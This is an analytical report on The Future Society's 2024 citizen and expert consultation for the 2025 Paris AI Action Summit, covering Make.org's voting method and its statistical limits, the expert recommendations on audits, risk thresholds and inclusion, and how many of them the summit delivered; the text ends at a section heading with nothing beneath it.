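# The Future Society's global consultation for the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

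## Who ran the consultation and how it was meant to reach the summit

In autumn 2024, The Future Society and four French partner organisations asked the public and specialists what the international summit on artificial intelligence (AI) in Paris the following February should achieve. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and international agreements that steer how companies and states build and use AI. In the citizen vote, 11,661 people took part, and anyone could propose ideas online and vote on those of others. More than 200 experts also sent written submissions, from which the organisers drew 15 recommended deliverables, or concrete products and decisions for the summit to produce. After the summit, The Future Society counted 55% of the recommendations as implemented. How much the consultation contributed to that depends partly on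 how its findings reached the people preparing the summit, and on how late they arrived.

### The summit and its five work streams

France hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), it built on the summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. The British hosts had concentrated on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, but France chose a wider agenda. Partnership on AI is a body that brings companies and non-profits together on AI policy. Its *AI Action Summit*, written by a member of the Paris steering committee, describes a move away from the safety focus of the British and Korean summits towards open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion.

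In March 2024, President Emmanuel Macron appointed Anne Bouverot, an engineer and company director, to organise the summit (AFNU, 2025). Under her, five thematic envoys each coordinated a "contact group" of officials, companies, researchers and non-governmental organisations. The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes each group's work.

| Work stream | Envoy | What the group was preparing |
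|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | A global platform to share datasets, open models and other common resources |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | A network of observatories tracking AI's effects on jobs, and commitments from employers |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Wider use of AI across languages and sectors, with protection for copyright |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Open technical tools and common standards for safety and security |
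| Global governance of AI | Henri Verdier | A shared framework linking the existing international initiatives |

The contact groups had more than 700 members by the Presidency's count and more than 800 by the Foreign Ministry's, and had met regularly since the summer of 2024. A steering committee drawn from some 40 countries and international institutions, with members from universities, business and civil society, gave them general guidance, but the groups were responsible for producing the summit's results. A contact group or its envoy was therefore the obvious route for a citizen's or expert's idea to become one of those results.

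### The organisers and their ties to the state

Five organisations launched the consultation, according to the announcement that opened it, *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society* (2024). Make.org, a French platform for large online consultations, ran the citizen vote, and The Future Society led the work with experts. The other three were the Technology and Global Affairs Innovation Hub at Sciences Po, the Paris university best known for political science; the AI & Society Institute; and the French Digital Council (CNNum in French). The announcement lists no separate tasks for these three.

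The AI & Society Institute is an academic body whose founders include the École normale supérieure (ENS) and the universities Paris-Dauphine and PSL, according to ENS-PSL's *The AI & Society Institute*. It also had a close link to the summit's management. When the institute started work in December 2023, Fondation Abeona (2023), whose board Bouverot chaired, announced that she co-chaired the institute's steering committee. Three months later Macron put her in charge of the summit. ENS-PSL's *AI and Society Institute* lists her on the committee with Constance de Leusse, the institute's executive director, who was also affiliated with Sciences Po and spoke for the consultation at its launch.

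So the official who received the findings had helped to steer one of the bodies that collected them, which presumably made it easier to get the findings heard. It also makes the consultation less independent than a list of universities and non-profits might suggest, especially since CNNum was itself an advisory body of the French state. CNNum dated from 2011, and CIANum (2026), the council for AI and digital affairs, replaced it in 2025.

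The organisers announced the consultation as a partnership with the French Presidency. The insurer AXA and Capgemini Invent, part of the consultancy Capgemini, supported it. Make.org's project page for the vote also lists an organisation called Fathom as a supporter. Neither the announcement nor the project page gives any amounts for this support.

### From the launch to the envoys

The announcement invited contributions in English or French from 18 September to 15 November 2024. Citizens and civil society organisations could take part in the Make.org debate, while academic experts, research institutes and civil society organisations could send written contributions on the summit's themes through a separate platform.

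The citizen vote ran on slightly different dates. Make.org's report on the vote, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), gives 16 September as the opening date, whereas its results page gives 18 September. Make.org originally planned to close the vote on 28 October but extended it to 4 November. The report is dated 21 November, less than a week after the deadline for written contributions. The Future Society published an interim report on the contributions of 84 experts, then a final report that combined the expert and citizen parts of the consultation.

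The consultation's organisers promised to publish a summary of the contributions and to present it to the summit's organisers in December. Make.org told participants that their proposals and votes would go to the summit's working groups, meaning the contact groups under the five envoys.

A handover in December left six to ten weeks before the summit opened, including the Christmas holidays. The contact groups had been working since the summer. Tisné's group on public interest AI, with more than 200 members, had started in June. When the consultation launched, Axel Dauchez, president and co-founder of Make.org, welcomed it for opening the "upstream phase" of the summit to as many people as possible, but much of that phase was over by the time the findings were due. Findings that arrived in December could still support a draft a group was already working on, or help an envoy defend it, but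 getting dozens of governments to agree on something new in that time would have been far harder.

The organisers continued to present the results after December. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, de Leusse and Dauchez spoke about them at a morning of debate that CNNum held with France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a constitutional assembly that represents organised civil society. The transcript in the Conseil national du numérique's *IA : la voie citoyenne* shows that Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, was among the opening speakers. On 11 February, The Future Society was a partner in an event on civil society and the global governance of AI, according to the French digital policy think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025). These events brought publicity but came too late to have much bearing on what the contact groups had prepared.

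### What the French state had promised

The organisers promised to deliver a summary, but on the published evidence the government committed itself to very little. The launch announcement does not require the Presidency to adopt any proposal, reply to one, or explain why it rejected one. The Presidency mentions the consultation once in its press kit, crediting it to the five organisers and noting that it generated "several thousand contributions".

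That mention comes in a list of ways people outside government had helped to prepare the summit. The others included some 100 preparatory events around the world and a call by the Paris Peace Forum for AI projects in the public interest. About 50 projects were selected and given a place in the summit's programme. The Presidency described no equivalent result for the consultation. Other bodies also sent in advice. On 14 January, CESE delivered an opinion on AI in the public interest, which it described as the first contribution from civil society to propose a framework for acceptable uses of AI (CESE, 2025).

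Bouverot's statements just before the summit leave it unclear how much weight the consultation carried. In her introduction to the press kit, she wrote that "respondents" across the world did not want to be passive consumers of AI services and wanted to help design and govern them. She may well have had the consultation in mind, though she did not name it. On 5 February, in her opening statement to the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament's lower house, she announced a foundation for AI in the public interest and a coalition for sustainable AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She did not connect either initiative with the consultation.

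People in French civil society were complaining at the time about the lack of replies to consultations, including this one. On 6 February Renaissance Numérique (2025) asked the summit's organisers to impose a "duty to respond to contributions", arguing that consultations often have no mechanism for responding. Had such a duty applied in December, each envoy would have had to state which recommendations the group was taking up, and those statements could be checked against the summit's results. Without them, anyone who wants to know what the consultation changed has to compare the recommendations with the outcomes and guess at the link.

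### Was it the first of its scale?

The Future Society wrote that no previous global AI summit had included "such extensive stakeholder engagement" in its preparation. The Bletchley Park summit is the natural test of that claim, because the UK government published an account, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), of whom it had listened to.

Officials there counted 24 events. The government worked with six partners, including the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade association techUK, "to ensure the widest range of domestic voices". It also held roundtables with chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. Hundreds of individuals and organisations attended, and more took part in online question-and-answer sessions. There was no vote, and the government did not try to measure how much support any view had. It warned in its summary that a listed point might come from a single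 participant. It last updated that summary on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened.

Britain had asked for views on AI in larger formal exercises before that, but these concerned national policy. According to an opinion article in City AM, *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*, the minister for AI answered a question about public participation by citing a survey for the national AI strategy, which drew over 400 responses, and a white paper on regulation, which drew comments from over 400 individuals and organisations. Members of the public did take part in events around the Bletchley Park summit, through the People's Panel on AI at the AI Fringe, a programme that complemented the official summit.

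The claim holds on headcount, since the Paris consultation had far more participants than the British engagement for Bletchley Park. It also invited people from other countries, although it worked in only two languages, while the British engagement sought mainly domestic views. The French organisers added a way for anyone to propose an idea and for others to show how much support it had.

But a headcount gives equal weight to a few clicks on a website and an afternoon with a minister. Ministers attended most of the British events, so participants could argue their case directly to people with power over the agenda. The closer French equivalent is the work of Bouverot's own team, which included contact groups and five civil society meetings that drew more than 500 organisations. The consultation, which was additional to that work, was much broader than anything the British government had arranged,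 but its participants had less direct contact with decision-makers.

The Future Society had also used this format before. *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the organisation's seven-month debate, held online and at 21 events, in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Russian. CNNum was already among its 17 partners. About 2,200 people took part, writing 1,291 proposals and casting 2,074 votes, or about one each. In the 2024 citizen vote, participants cast about ten votes each on average, and only a small minority can have written a proposal. The earlier debate was thus smaller but required more of its participants. It led to recommendations for policymakers in general, and The Future Society released the report at the European Parliament in September 2018. In 2024, by contrast, the organisers had a summit with a fixed date and five envoys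 to whom they could address their findings.

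## What citizens proposed and how they voted

Citizens voted on single-sentence proposals. Make.org's *terms of service* (2023) allowed anyone registered on the platform to submit up to 100 proposals per consultation, each beginning with "We should" and no longer than 140 characters. Moderators read each proposal before it went online. The rules barred anything illegal, promotional or off topic, and anything that promoted or denigrated a party, organisation or public figure.

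Visitors could vote "agree", "disagree" or "blank" without opening an account. Make.org's results page shows blank votes as neutral and says voters could also tag a proposal with labels such as "Realistic" or "Nonsense!". The 11,661 participants cast 121,325 votes, exceeding Make.org's target of 100,000.

Make.org reports that participants submitted 575 proposals. Even if nobody submitted more than one, fewer than 5% of participants made a proposal. Make.org validated 502 of the proposals and based its findings on those. The results page lists 649 proposals, and Make.org does not explain the discrepancy.

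### How Make.org turned votes into findings

After the vote, Make.org sorted the validated proposals into zones. Proposals with more than 60% of votes in favour went into the consensus zone. Those with fewer than 60% in favour and more than 15% against went into the controversy zone. Make.org classed proposals with more than 60% of votes against as rejected, and put those with more than 40% neutral votes in a separate zone.

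It then dropped the borderline cases. A proposal needed more than 63% in favour to count towards a popular idea, or fewer than 55% in favour and more than 20% against to count towards a controversial one. Analysts read the remaining proposals and grouped similar ones into broader "ideas", 15 popular and 9 controversial. Make.org credits this work to its sociologists and data scientists in *The Power of Consensus*, an article about its method.

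One participant, signing as Maryline, wrote that "we need to stop using AI" because people were already putting it to perverse uses. The votes on her proposal were 49% in favour, 39% against and 12% neutral. Support below 60% kept it out of the consensus zone, and opposition above 15% put it in the controversy zone. It also met the stricter filter of less than 55% support and more than 20% opposition. The analysts grouped 14 proposals into an idea called "Stop the use of AI", presumably including hers and another that called for an outright ban (44% for, 38% against).

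Some proposals labeled "controversial", such as Maryline's, had more supporters than opponents. The label also covers a proposal to bring AI management and decision-making tools into hospital administration to save money, which 59% opposed and 28% supported. With two more points of opposition, it would have counted as rejected. Of the 18 proposals Make.org lists as the most controversial, four had a majority against them.

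The results page does not give the number of votes behind each percentage, but a validated proposal received about 240 votes on average. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) treat the votes a proposal received as a sample of those it would have received if every participant had voted on it, and calculate a 95% confidence interval from them. For a proposal with 240 votes and 49% support, the same calculation gives a range of roughly 43% to 55%. A difference of three points, such as that between the two consensus thresholds, could therefore be due to chance. Maryline's proposal might also not have stayed ahead if everyone had voted on it. However, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between her 49% and the 80% or more that the best-supported ideas received.

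Lequeu and colleagues, one of whom works at Make.org, also warn more generally that participants in a large consultation can look at only a small fraction of the proposals, and that the missing votes can give a false picture of consensus, conflict and minority support. In the summit vote, the average participant cast about ten votes, covering about 2% of the validated proposals. Make.org's terms of service do not guarantee how often a proposal appears or how many people see it, so two proposals may have had quite different voters. Some other platforms fill in missing votes with predictions, which can introduce other distortions. Make.org does not mention doing this in its description of its method.

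The percentages for whole ideas need more caution than those for single proposals. Nobody voted on the 24 ideas, because the analysts wrote them after the vote. An idea's support comes from votes on the proposals inside it, and popular ideas include only proposals that passed the 63% filter, so a similar proposal with 58% support would not have counted. The published figure for an idea therefore probably overstates support for the subject as a whole.

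Eight of the 15 popular ideas in this vote were each based on ten or fewer proposals. Make.org writes in *The Power of Consensus* that an idea typically represents dozens or even hundreds, which it says ensures statistical reliability.

### Agreement on oversight, division over use

The four ideas at the top of the results page all concern control over AI or its effects. Monitoring AI's expansion and defining its role in society received 86% support, harmonising ethics and global governance 85%, safeguarding democracies 84%, and strengthening legal frameworks 81%.

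Under the first idea, participants wanted humans to keep control of AI and make the decisions themselves. Under the second, some asked for a global or European ethics committee, or for regular reports on AI modelled on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Proposals on democracy mainly addressed AI-generated fake news and foreign interference, and some participants wanted to use AI to detect such manipulation. Proposals on legal frameworks included a dedicated government agency and a system for platforms similar to CE marking, the label by which manufacturers declare that a product meets European rules.

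The table shows all 24 ideas, with the number of proposals that Make.org's report assigns to each.

| Theme | Popular ideas | Controversial ideas |
|---|---|---|
| AI education | Train people in ethical use and awareness of bias (17) | Put AI into school curricula, as a subject and a tool (21); widen access to AI (10) |
| Governance and democracy | Monitor AI's expansion and define its role (34); harmonise ethics and global governance (20); safeguard democracies (13); strengthen legal frameworks (12) | Use AI to guide public policy and democratic processes (19) |
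| Impact on society | Limit AI to specific uses and sectors (27); manage its effects on work (8); protect intellectual property and the arts (6) | Make job transition programmes general (14); stop the use of AI (14) |
| Transparency and trust | Make AI-generated content easy to identify (11); secure personal data (8); fund research on AI biases (7) | None |
| Public interest | Develop AI for health diagnostics (6); bring AI gradually into public services (5) | Ease administrative procedures (56); address public interest issues (17); streamline public administration (14); simplify access to justice (6) |
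| Environment | Limit AI's environmental impact (10); anticipate natural crises (5) | None |

Participants most often proposed using AI to ease dealings with the public administration, but the idea divided voters. Some 56 proposals, more than a tenth of all those validated, asked for this, for example by tracking requests in real time or showing people which benefits they could claim. One of these, to simplify all administrative procedures and rules with AI, drew 43% for and 43% against. The people who wrote proposals were evidently keener on such uses than the people who voted.

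Proposals to save money through automation did poorly. Besides the hospital proposal, slightly more votes went against using AI as a "cost killer" in certain administrations (44%) than for it (40%). Yet voters supported bringing AI into public services gradually, with people still responsible for understanding what citizens need. Opinion on AI in the justice system also depended on the task. Half the votes favoured a major role for AI in judicial investigations, including old cases, with 36% against. Using AI to help judges manage and sentence repeat offenders received 33% support and 55% opposition.

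At the February debate, Axel Dauchez of Make.org said participants were fairly open to AI, including in public services and health diagnostics, but wanted active vigilance over how it was applied, according to the transcript from the Conseil national du numérique. He said they did not support AI replacing human decisions. That fits with the votes on sentencing and with the health proposals, in which AI would help doctors diagnose disease and assess risk.

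Many voters seem to have objected to promoting AI at all, regardless of who made the decisions. A proposal for AI tools to help students revise, for instance by creating practice exercises, split voters 40% to 40%, even though no human decision was at stake. Only 32% supported building confidence in AI and making it an ethical tool at everyone's service, while 53% were against.

Voters were more united about partial restrictions than about a complete ban. One popular idea was to limit AI to specific uses and sectors, with proposals for restrictions in education, recruitment and the arms industry. Another, on the environment, included halting AI's development if it became too harmful. A ban was divisive, but its supporters outnumbered its opponents in both published examples.

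*Citizens and Experts Unite*, The Future Society's summary of the whole consultation, reports that participants favour "targeted implementation" where AI has clearly demonstrated its value and people can manage the risks. The popular ideas, above all health diagnostics, support this. But the summary leaves out the sizeable group who wanted to stop using AI, so citizens appear more comfortable with it than they did in the votes.

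### Who the voters were

Participants chose whether to take part, and Make.org influenced who heard about the vote, since it reaches people through targeted media campaigns and partner networks, according to *The Power of Consensus*. People who respond may care or worry more about AI than others do. More votes would not have removed that bias, and the confidence interval above does not account for it, because the interval covers only random variation in which participants voted on which proposal.

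The wording of the question also mattered, because "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" presupposes that AI can serve the public good. People who doubted this had no obvious way to answer and may have left the page. The 14 proposals to stop using AI came from people who answered anyway, so the vote may understate how many others shared their view. However, people who stayed could still vote against proposals, and many did.

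Older people cast a disproportionate share of the votes. The results page compares votes by age with the general population:

| Age | Share of votes | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 11% | 13% |
| 25–34 | 10% | 14% |
| 35–44 | 8% | 15% |
| 45–54 | 16% | 16% |
| 55–64 | 24% | 16% |
| 65 and over | 29% | 26% |

People aged 55 to 64 cast 50% more votes than their share of the population would suggest, while people aged 35 to 44 cast about half as many as theirs would. If the two groups differ in their attitudes to AI in schools or at work, the totals lean towards the older group's views. Make.org reports no weighting to correct for this. Men cast 50% of the votes, women 46% and non-binary people 4%.

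Some proposals may have come from organisations, which the platform's rules allowed to take part through a representative. One of the 18 most controversial proposals is signed "Axa", the name of one of the consultation's sponsors. It called for training people to use AI at work and showing them how it could improve their performance, and it drew 45% for and 38% against. The results page does not show whether the insurer itself submitted it.

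The greatest doubt is about where the participants lived. The Future Society says the consultation gathered insights from more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts "worldwide", and the organisers addressed their launch announcement to people around the world. But Make.org published no breakdown of the citizen vote by country. It compared participants' ages with those of the French population, using figures from INSEE, the French statistics institute. In *The Power of Consensus*, Make.org describes the participants as "thousands of Europeans".

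The proposals also suggest a largely French public. Two of the 18 most controversial ones appear in French on the English version of the results page, and several others appear under French first names such as Maryline, Jeannine and Gégé. Names are weak evidence, since French speakers live in many countries, but nothing in the published results points to substantial participation from outside Europe. Make.org's report on a later French consultation about AI, *Dialogue national IA* (2025), breaks down the participation of 33,922 people by region. Without similar figures for the summit vote, "global" can only be taken to mean that people worldwide were free to take part. The 86% support for monitoring AI comes from self-selected participants, probably most of them in France.

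## What the experts submitted and what the report recommended

Experts could submit policy papers, while citizens' proposals were limited to 140 characters. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge published its submission as *Priorities for the 2025 French AI Action Summit*. The centre says the organisers invited both individuals and organisations. Its submission covered the future of work, AI's environmental impact and trust in AI, and recommended a "socio-technical" approach to policy, which examines how AI systems affect people across society.

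### People or organisations?

The Future Society says it engaged over 200 "leading voices" from academia, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations. OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* gives the same figure but calls them "expert organizations". *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) uses both descriptions, even though three of its four authors worked at The Future Society.

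"Over 200 contributors" is the safest description of who was behind The Future Society's final report, because the figure probably includes both individuals and institutions. Individuals could write in their own name, while some contributors, including OpenMined and the Minderoo Centre, wrote as institutions. The Future Society calls these contributors "experts", as it does the 84 who contributed to its interim report. "Experts" is a better reading than "organisations", since it is unlikely that every contributor represented a separate one.

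The Future Society says they came from five continents. That would be true even if nearly all of them lived in Europe.

### From submissions to deliverables

The Future Society describes its method as "structured dialogue and in-depth analysis" that considered how governments and others could carry out a proposal and coordinate their work. This involved much more judgement than sorting proposals by percentage, as Make.org did. According to the launch announcement, only citizens were offered a vote, so a proposal's place among the 15 deliverables does not show how many experts supported it.

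The Future Society also had its own policy positions. Around the time of the consultation, it published *Weaving a Safety Net*, a report on how national AI safety institutes could cooperate. Cooperation between those institutes became one of the deliverables, though the idea may have come from contributors, at least one of whom had also argued for it.

That contributor was OpenMined, which works on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing private data or trade secrets. OpenMined says its submission "inspired" four deliverables: global auditing standards, a report card on companies' commitments, joint testing by the safety institutes, and an "AI Commons" for citizens. One of more than 200 contributors thus claims a part in over a quarter of the list. Other experts may well have proposed the same things, particularly audits, so OpenMined was not necessarily the only source. It also had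 an interest in the result, because auditors inspecting confidential systems would need the kind of technology it develops.

The Future Society grouped its recommendations under five priorities. The table lists the measures it names in its summary and the three further deliverables in OpenMined's account, which are placed here under the priorities by subject. Some of the listed measures may be parts of a single deliverable.

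| Priority | Measures |
|---|---|
| Global governance with many stakeholders | International Scientific Cooperation on AI Risks; mechanisms for including civil society and the Global South |
| Shared standards for safe AI | AI Corporation Commitments Report Card; risk thresholds; Global AI Auditing Standards; Collaborative Testing Framework for the safety institutes |
| AI education | Global AI Education and Critical Thinking Initiative; International Task Force on labour market disruption |
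| Environmental sustainability | GreenAI Leaderboard; mandatory efficiency standards |
| Public interest uses | AI Commons; applications in healthcare, climate action and the fight against disinformation |

### Holding companies to their promises

AI companies made many voluntary commitments at earlier summits, but OpenMined points out that nobody had a mechanism for checking whether the companies kept them. A report card would be a regular, published assessment of each company. To be credible, it would have to come from governments or an independent body, and companies would have to supply evidence.

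Academics have shown that such scoring is possible. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. But the researchers relied on companies' public disclosures, so a low score could mean either that a company had broken its promise or that it had not disclosed what it was doing. OpenMined's submission addressed this by suggesting ways to verify commitments while protecting sensitive information.

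A report card can only measure companies against their own promises, which they can change. This is one argument for agreeing in advance on risk thresholds, which are levels of danger or capability at which development must pause or face stricter oversight. For a threshold to work, someone has to choose a dangerous capability, devise a test for it and decide what happens if a model shows it. If this is left until the model exists, the developer has already spent the money and has a strong reason to continue.

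Several companies had set their own thresholds. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Governments could make it harder to weaken such commitments by agreeing on thresholds and giving a regulator power to enforce them, but this requires far more of them than a report card does. The technical work was also unfinished two months after the Paris summit, when Jeanmaire and colleagues were still recommending that the next summit set up working groups to define thresholds.

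### Audits and joint tests

OpenMined argues that AI needs auditing standards because companies have deployed it faster than anyone has developed consistent, independent ways to inspect it. Under the proposed standards, auditors would assess a system's risks before release, monitor it in use and assess its impact after release. Their work would include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. The standards would also set rules for reporting safety problems.

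Governments and standards bodies would have to write these rules, and companies would have to let auditors in. David Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, whom Jeanmaire and colleagues quote, wants external auditors to be certified as competent and neutral. He sees a basic conflict of interest in companies evaluating their own products for compliance with laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

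Joint testing already had an obvious body to carry it out. Several governments had set up AI safety institutes to study and test advanced models, and in November 2024 these institutes formed an international network, which met in San Francisco and agreed on priorities. OpenMined argued that the network needed shared testing protocols and a strong coordinating arm so that institutes could exchange knowledge and run tests together. The institutes could do much of this themselves if their governments gave them the staff and the mandate. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and focuses on the science behind evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

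### Who gets a say

Private companies do most AI development, and OpenMined argues that citizens, especially those from marginalised communities, have few chances to influence systems that affect their lives. Its AI Commons would let people around the world help shape how developers design and use AI. The nearest official counterpart was the sharing platform that Martin Tisné's contact group was preparing. But access to an open model is useful mainly to people with the skills to modify it, so such a platform would not by itself give most citizens a say in design. Developers would also have to seek citizens' views and act on them.

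The proposed inclusion mechanism would give civil society and the Global South (broadly, the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) a role in making the rules. One reason, according to Jhalak Kakkar, who directs the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University in Delhi, in Jeanmaire and colleagues' study, is that developers often build AI in rich settings and it then causes unintended harm in poorer ones, where local organisations understand the conditions better. Summit hosts and international bodies would have to give such organisations a part in setting agendas and a place in expert groups. Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance* (2025), an opinion piece signed by more than 40 experts, also calls for meaningful inclusion and proposes three measures, including a duty to respond to contributions.

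### Jobs and energy

The Future Society placed the task force on labour disruption under education, as a complement to a global initiative on AI skills and critical thinking. This suggests that it saw retraining as a large part of the response to job losses. Governments would have to set up the task force, which would be of little use without employers and unions. Unlike the observatories that the summit's own group on work was preparing, a task force would presumably have had to propose remedies as well as track the effects.

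At the morning of debate on 7 February 2025, workers from the tax administration, logistics and translation said that employers and public bodies had introduced automated systems without consulting staff, according to the Conseil national du numérique's transcript. They also complained that work had lost its meaning and jobs had become less secure. Training would not solve the lack of consultation. A task force could take up consultation at work, but it would then have to address employers' power to decide as well as employees' skills.

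The GreenAI Leaderboard would rank AI systems by energy efficiency, giving buyers information they usually lack and developers a reason to improve. Its organisers could begin with models that anyone can download and test, but would need developers' cooperation to rank closed models. A ranking of energy use would also miss much of the problem. Making equipment accounts for about 60% of digital technology's ecological footprint, according to *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, and demand can grow faster than efficiency. Mandatory efficiency standards would go further, since developers could not simply accept a low rank, but they would need legislation. None of the summit's five envoys had a dedicated environmental portfolio, so no envoy was clearly responsible for these proposals.

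### Did citizens and experts agree?

At the debate at CESE on 7 February, Constance de Leusse said the consultation's first finding was that experts and citizens shared most of their aspirations and solutions. In her view, this showed that citizens have good instincts.

The claim can be checked against Make.org's descriptions of the popular ideas:

| Expert measure | Nearest counterpart in the citizens' popular ideas |
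|---|---|
| Scientific cooperation on risks | Regular reports on AI, like those on climate change |
| Joint testing | An international virtual laboratory to test AI security |
| Auditing standards | Independent access to models for researchers; a scheme like CE marking |
| Risk thresholds | Halting AI's development if it harms the environment too much |
| Report card on commitments | A joint commitment that includes the AI giants, but no check on it |
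| Education initiative | Training in ethical use and awareness of bias |
| Task force on labour disruption | Planning for job losses and supporting those affected |
| Leaderboard and efficiency standards | Public awareness of AI's energy use; more modern data centres |
| Inclusion of civil society and the Global South | Citizen oversight, but nothing specific to the Global South |
| AI Commons | Public debates on where AI should and should not advance |

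Most of the expert measures have some counterpart, and a few are surprisingly close. The virtual testing laboratory, listed under an idea about research on bias, resembles what OpenMined wanted from the safety institutes. Both groups also supported public interest uses of AI for health, natural disasters and detecting disinformation.

Agreement on solutions is harder to find. Citizens wanted protection from job losses, for example, but disagreed about retraining, partly because some proposals would have forced companies to retrain staff or treated AI's effect on jobs as positive. They supported teaching people about AI's biases but were split over adding AI to school curricula, so their support for a global education initiative might have depended on what it taught. They were also divided over using AI for public interest issues in general, though they liked several specific uses.

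The named expert measures include no clear counterpart to some popular ideas, such as protecting artists' work, securing personal data and keeping AI out of certain sectors. The experts mostly proposed international institutions and technical checks, based on the assumption that AI will continue to spread, whereas many citizens wanted to decide first where it should be allowed.

How the organisers collected and sorted the material also made agreement more likely. They asked experts to write on the summit's themes, and Make.org filtered out proposals that divided voters before counting any idea as popular. Few experts would oppose the goals that remained. The two groups were also not wholly separate, since Make.org's breakdown by status indicates that academics and civil society accounted for about a tenth of participation in the citizen vote. A stricter test of agreement would have put the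 15 deliverables to the citizens, or asked the experts to vote on the citizens' proposals.

An exercise run by the City of Paris offers some outside support for the broad finding. Alice Rousset, who works for the city, described it at the same event. It consisted of hearings with more than 50 experts, an online consultation and a citizens' day with over 700 participants. Its first conclusions were that AI projects need transparency and control, including assessment before deployment, and that city staff and residents need training. Rousset, too, said AI must not replace human decisions. But this was another French exercise, and the city had not yet finished its recommendations.

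### Constructive vigilance

The Future Society called the common ground between the two groups "constructive vigilance", meaning support for using AI provided there are strong safeguards. Caroline Jeanmaire presented the results of both parts of the consultation to nearly 100 experts at a summit side event on 11 February. Renaissance Numérique (2025) used "constructive vigilance" to summarise what both groups expected of governments and companies.

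The phrase fairly describes the popular ideas and the deliverables. It covers the citizens who wanted AI to help doctors diagnose disease and the experts who wanted independent audits. But like the summary of the consultation, it leaves out the citizens who wanted to stop using AI. It is also vague enough to suit people who disagree about policy. For example, a government that publishes an energy ranking and one that forces a developer to halt training could both describe themselves as constructively vigilant.

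Soon after the summit, Jeanmaire and colleagues asked civil society organisations to rank ten measures drawn from suggestions at the side event, and 44 replied. A first place earned ten points, a second place nine, and so on. Legally binding "red lines" prohibiting certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems came first with an average of 7.25, followed by mandatory audits and verification of safety commitments with 6.52. Large projects using AI for health, climate and education came eighth with 3.77.

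The study treats higher scores as stronger consensus, but a measure would get the same average if all 44 organisations ranked it fourth or if half ranked it first and half seventh. The sample was also small and self-selected. Even so, these organisations ranked binding limits on AI well above new uses for it.

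## How much of it the summit delivered

On 28 February 2025, 17 days after the summit ended, The Future Society compared the consultation's recommendations with the summit's results in *Did the Paris AI Action Summit Deliver on the Priorities of Citizens and Experts?* It counted 55% of the recommendations as implemented. The organisation had largely written the recommendations itself, and any bias in its assessment could run either way, because a high figure would make the consultation look worthwhile, while a low one would strengthen the case for the measures it still wanted.

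### Four successes and four gaps

The February 2025 assessment lists four main successes. Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, started with €400 million and aimed to raise €2.5 billion. Observatories in 11 nations were to track how AI changes work. Scientists completed the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. The AI Energy Score gave the public ratings of AI models' energy use.

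"Implemented" seems to include projects that had only been launched, since Current AI had only 16% of the money it wanted and the network of observatories had just formed. The network still existed a year later, when the OECD's *AI@work Labs 2025 Report* (2026) traced it back to the Paris summit and set out the network's planned research.

Some of the matches are also loose. The experts' task force would have proposed remedies for job losses, which the observatories do not have to do, and Current AI does not give citizens the say in design that the AI Commons promised. The Energy Score, however, is very close to the GreenAI Leaderboard the experts had asked for.

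The gaps were risk thresholds, corporate accountability, education and the inclusion of civil society, though the summit did produce something on the last two. Companies made promises on training and digital skills in a Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* welcomes the pledge, but it covers employees and not the wider public. Democracy Without Borders reports on a new coalition for citizens' deliberation on AI, which France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom joined along with more than 80 civil society organisations and companies. Participants in the deliberations are to match their country's population by age, gender and education, which the citizen vote did not attempt. This could give governments a better picture of public opinion, but it does not give civil society a role in making the rules.

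### Where the 68% and 77% come from

The assessment cites citizen support of 68% for risk thresholds and 77% for corporate accountability. These figures matter because they make the two measures popular demands that governments ignored, not just expert recommendations, but they are hard to trace.

Neither appears on Make.org's results page for *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* The page gives percentages for four ideas, which scored between 81% and 86%, and none of the 18 most controversial proposals got more than 53%. The organisers did not ask citizens about thresholds, and citizens voted only on one another's proposals.

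The closest wording to a threshold in Make.org's *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* is a call for "halting the development of AI if it becomes too harmful". This appears under the idea of limiting AI's environmental impact, so support for it does not imply support for a pause when a model reaches a dangerous capability. The closest matches for corporate accountability are a joint commitment that includes the "AI giants" and independent access to models for researchers.

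Support of 68% or 77% would be normal for a single proposal in the consensus zone, or for an average of several. If the figures came from such proposals, someone decided afterwards which ones were about thresholds and which were about accountability. The figures may well reflect real support for controlling AI companies, but they are weak evidence that citizens wanted these two particular measures.

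### Testing the 55%

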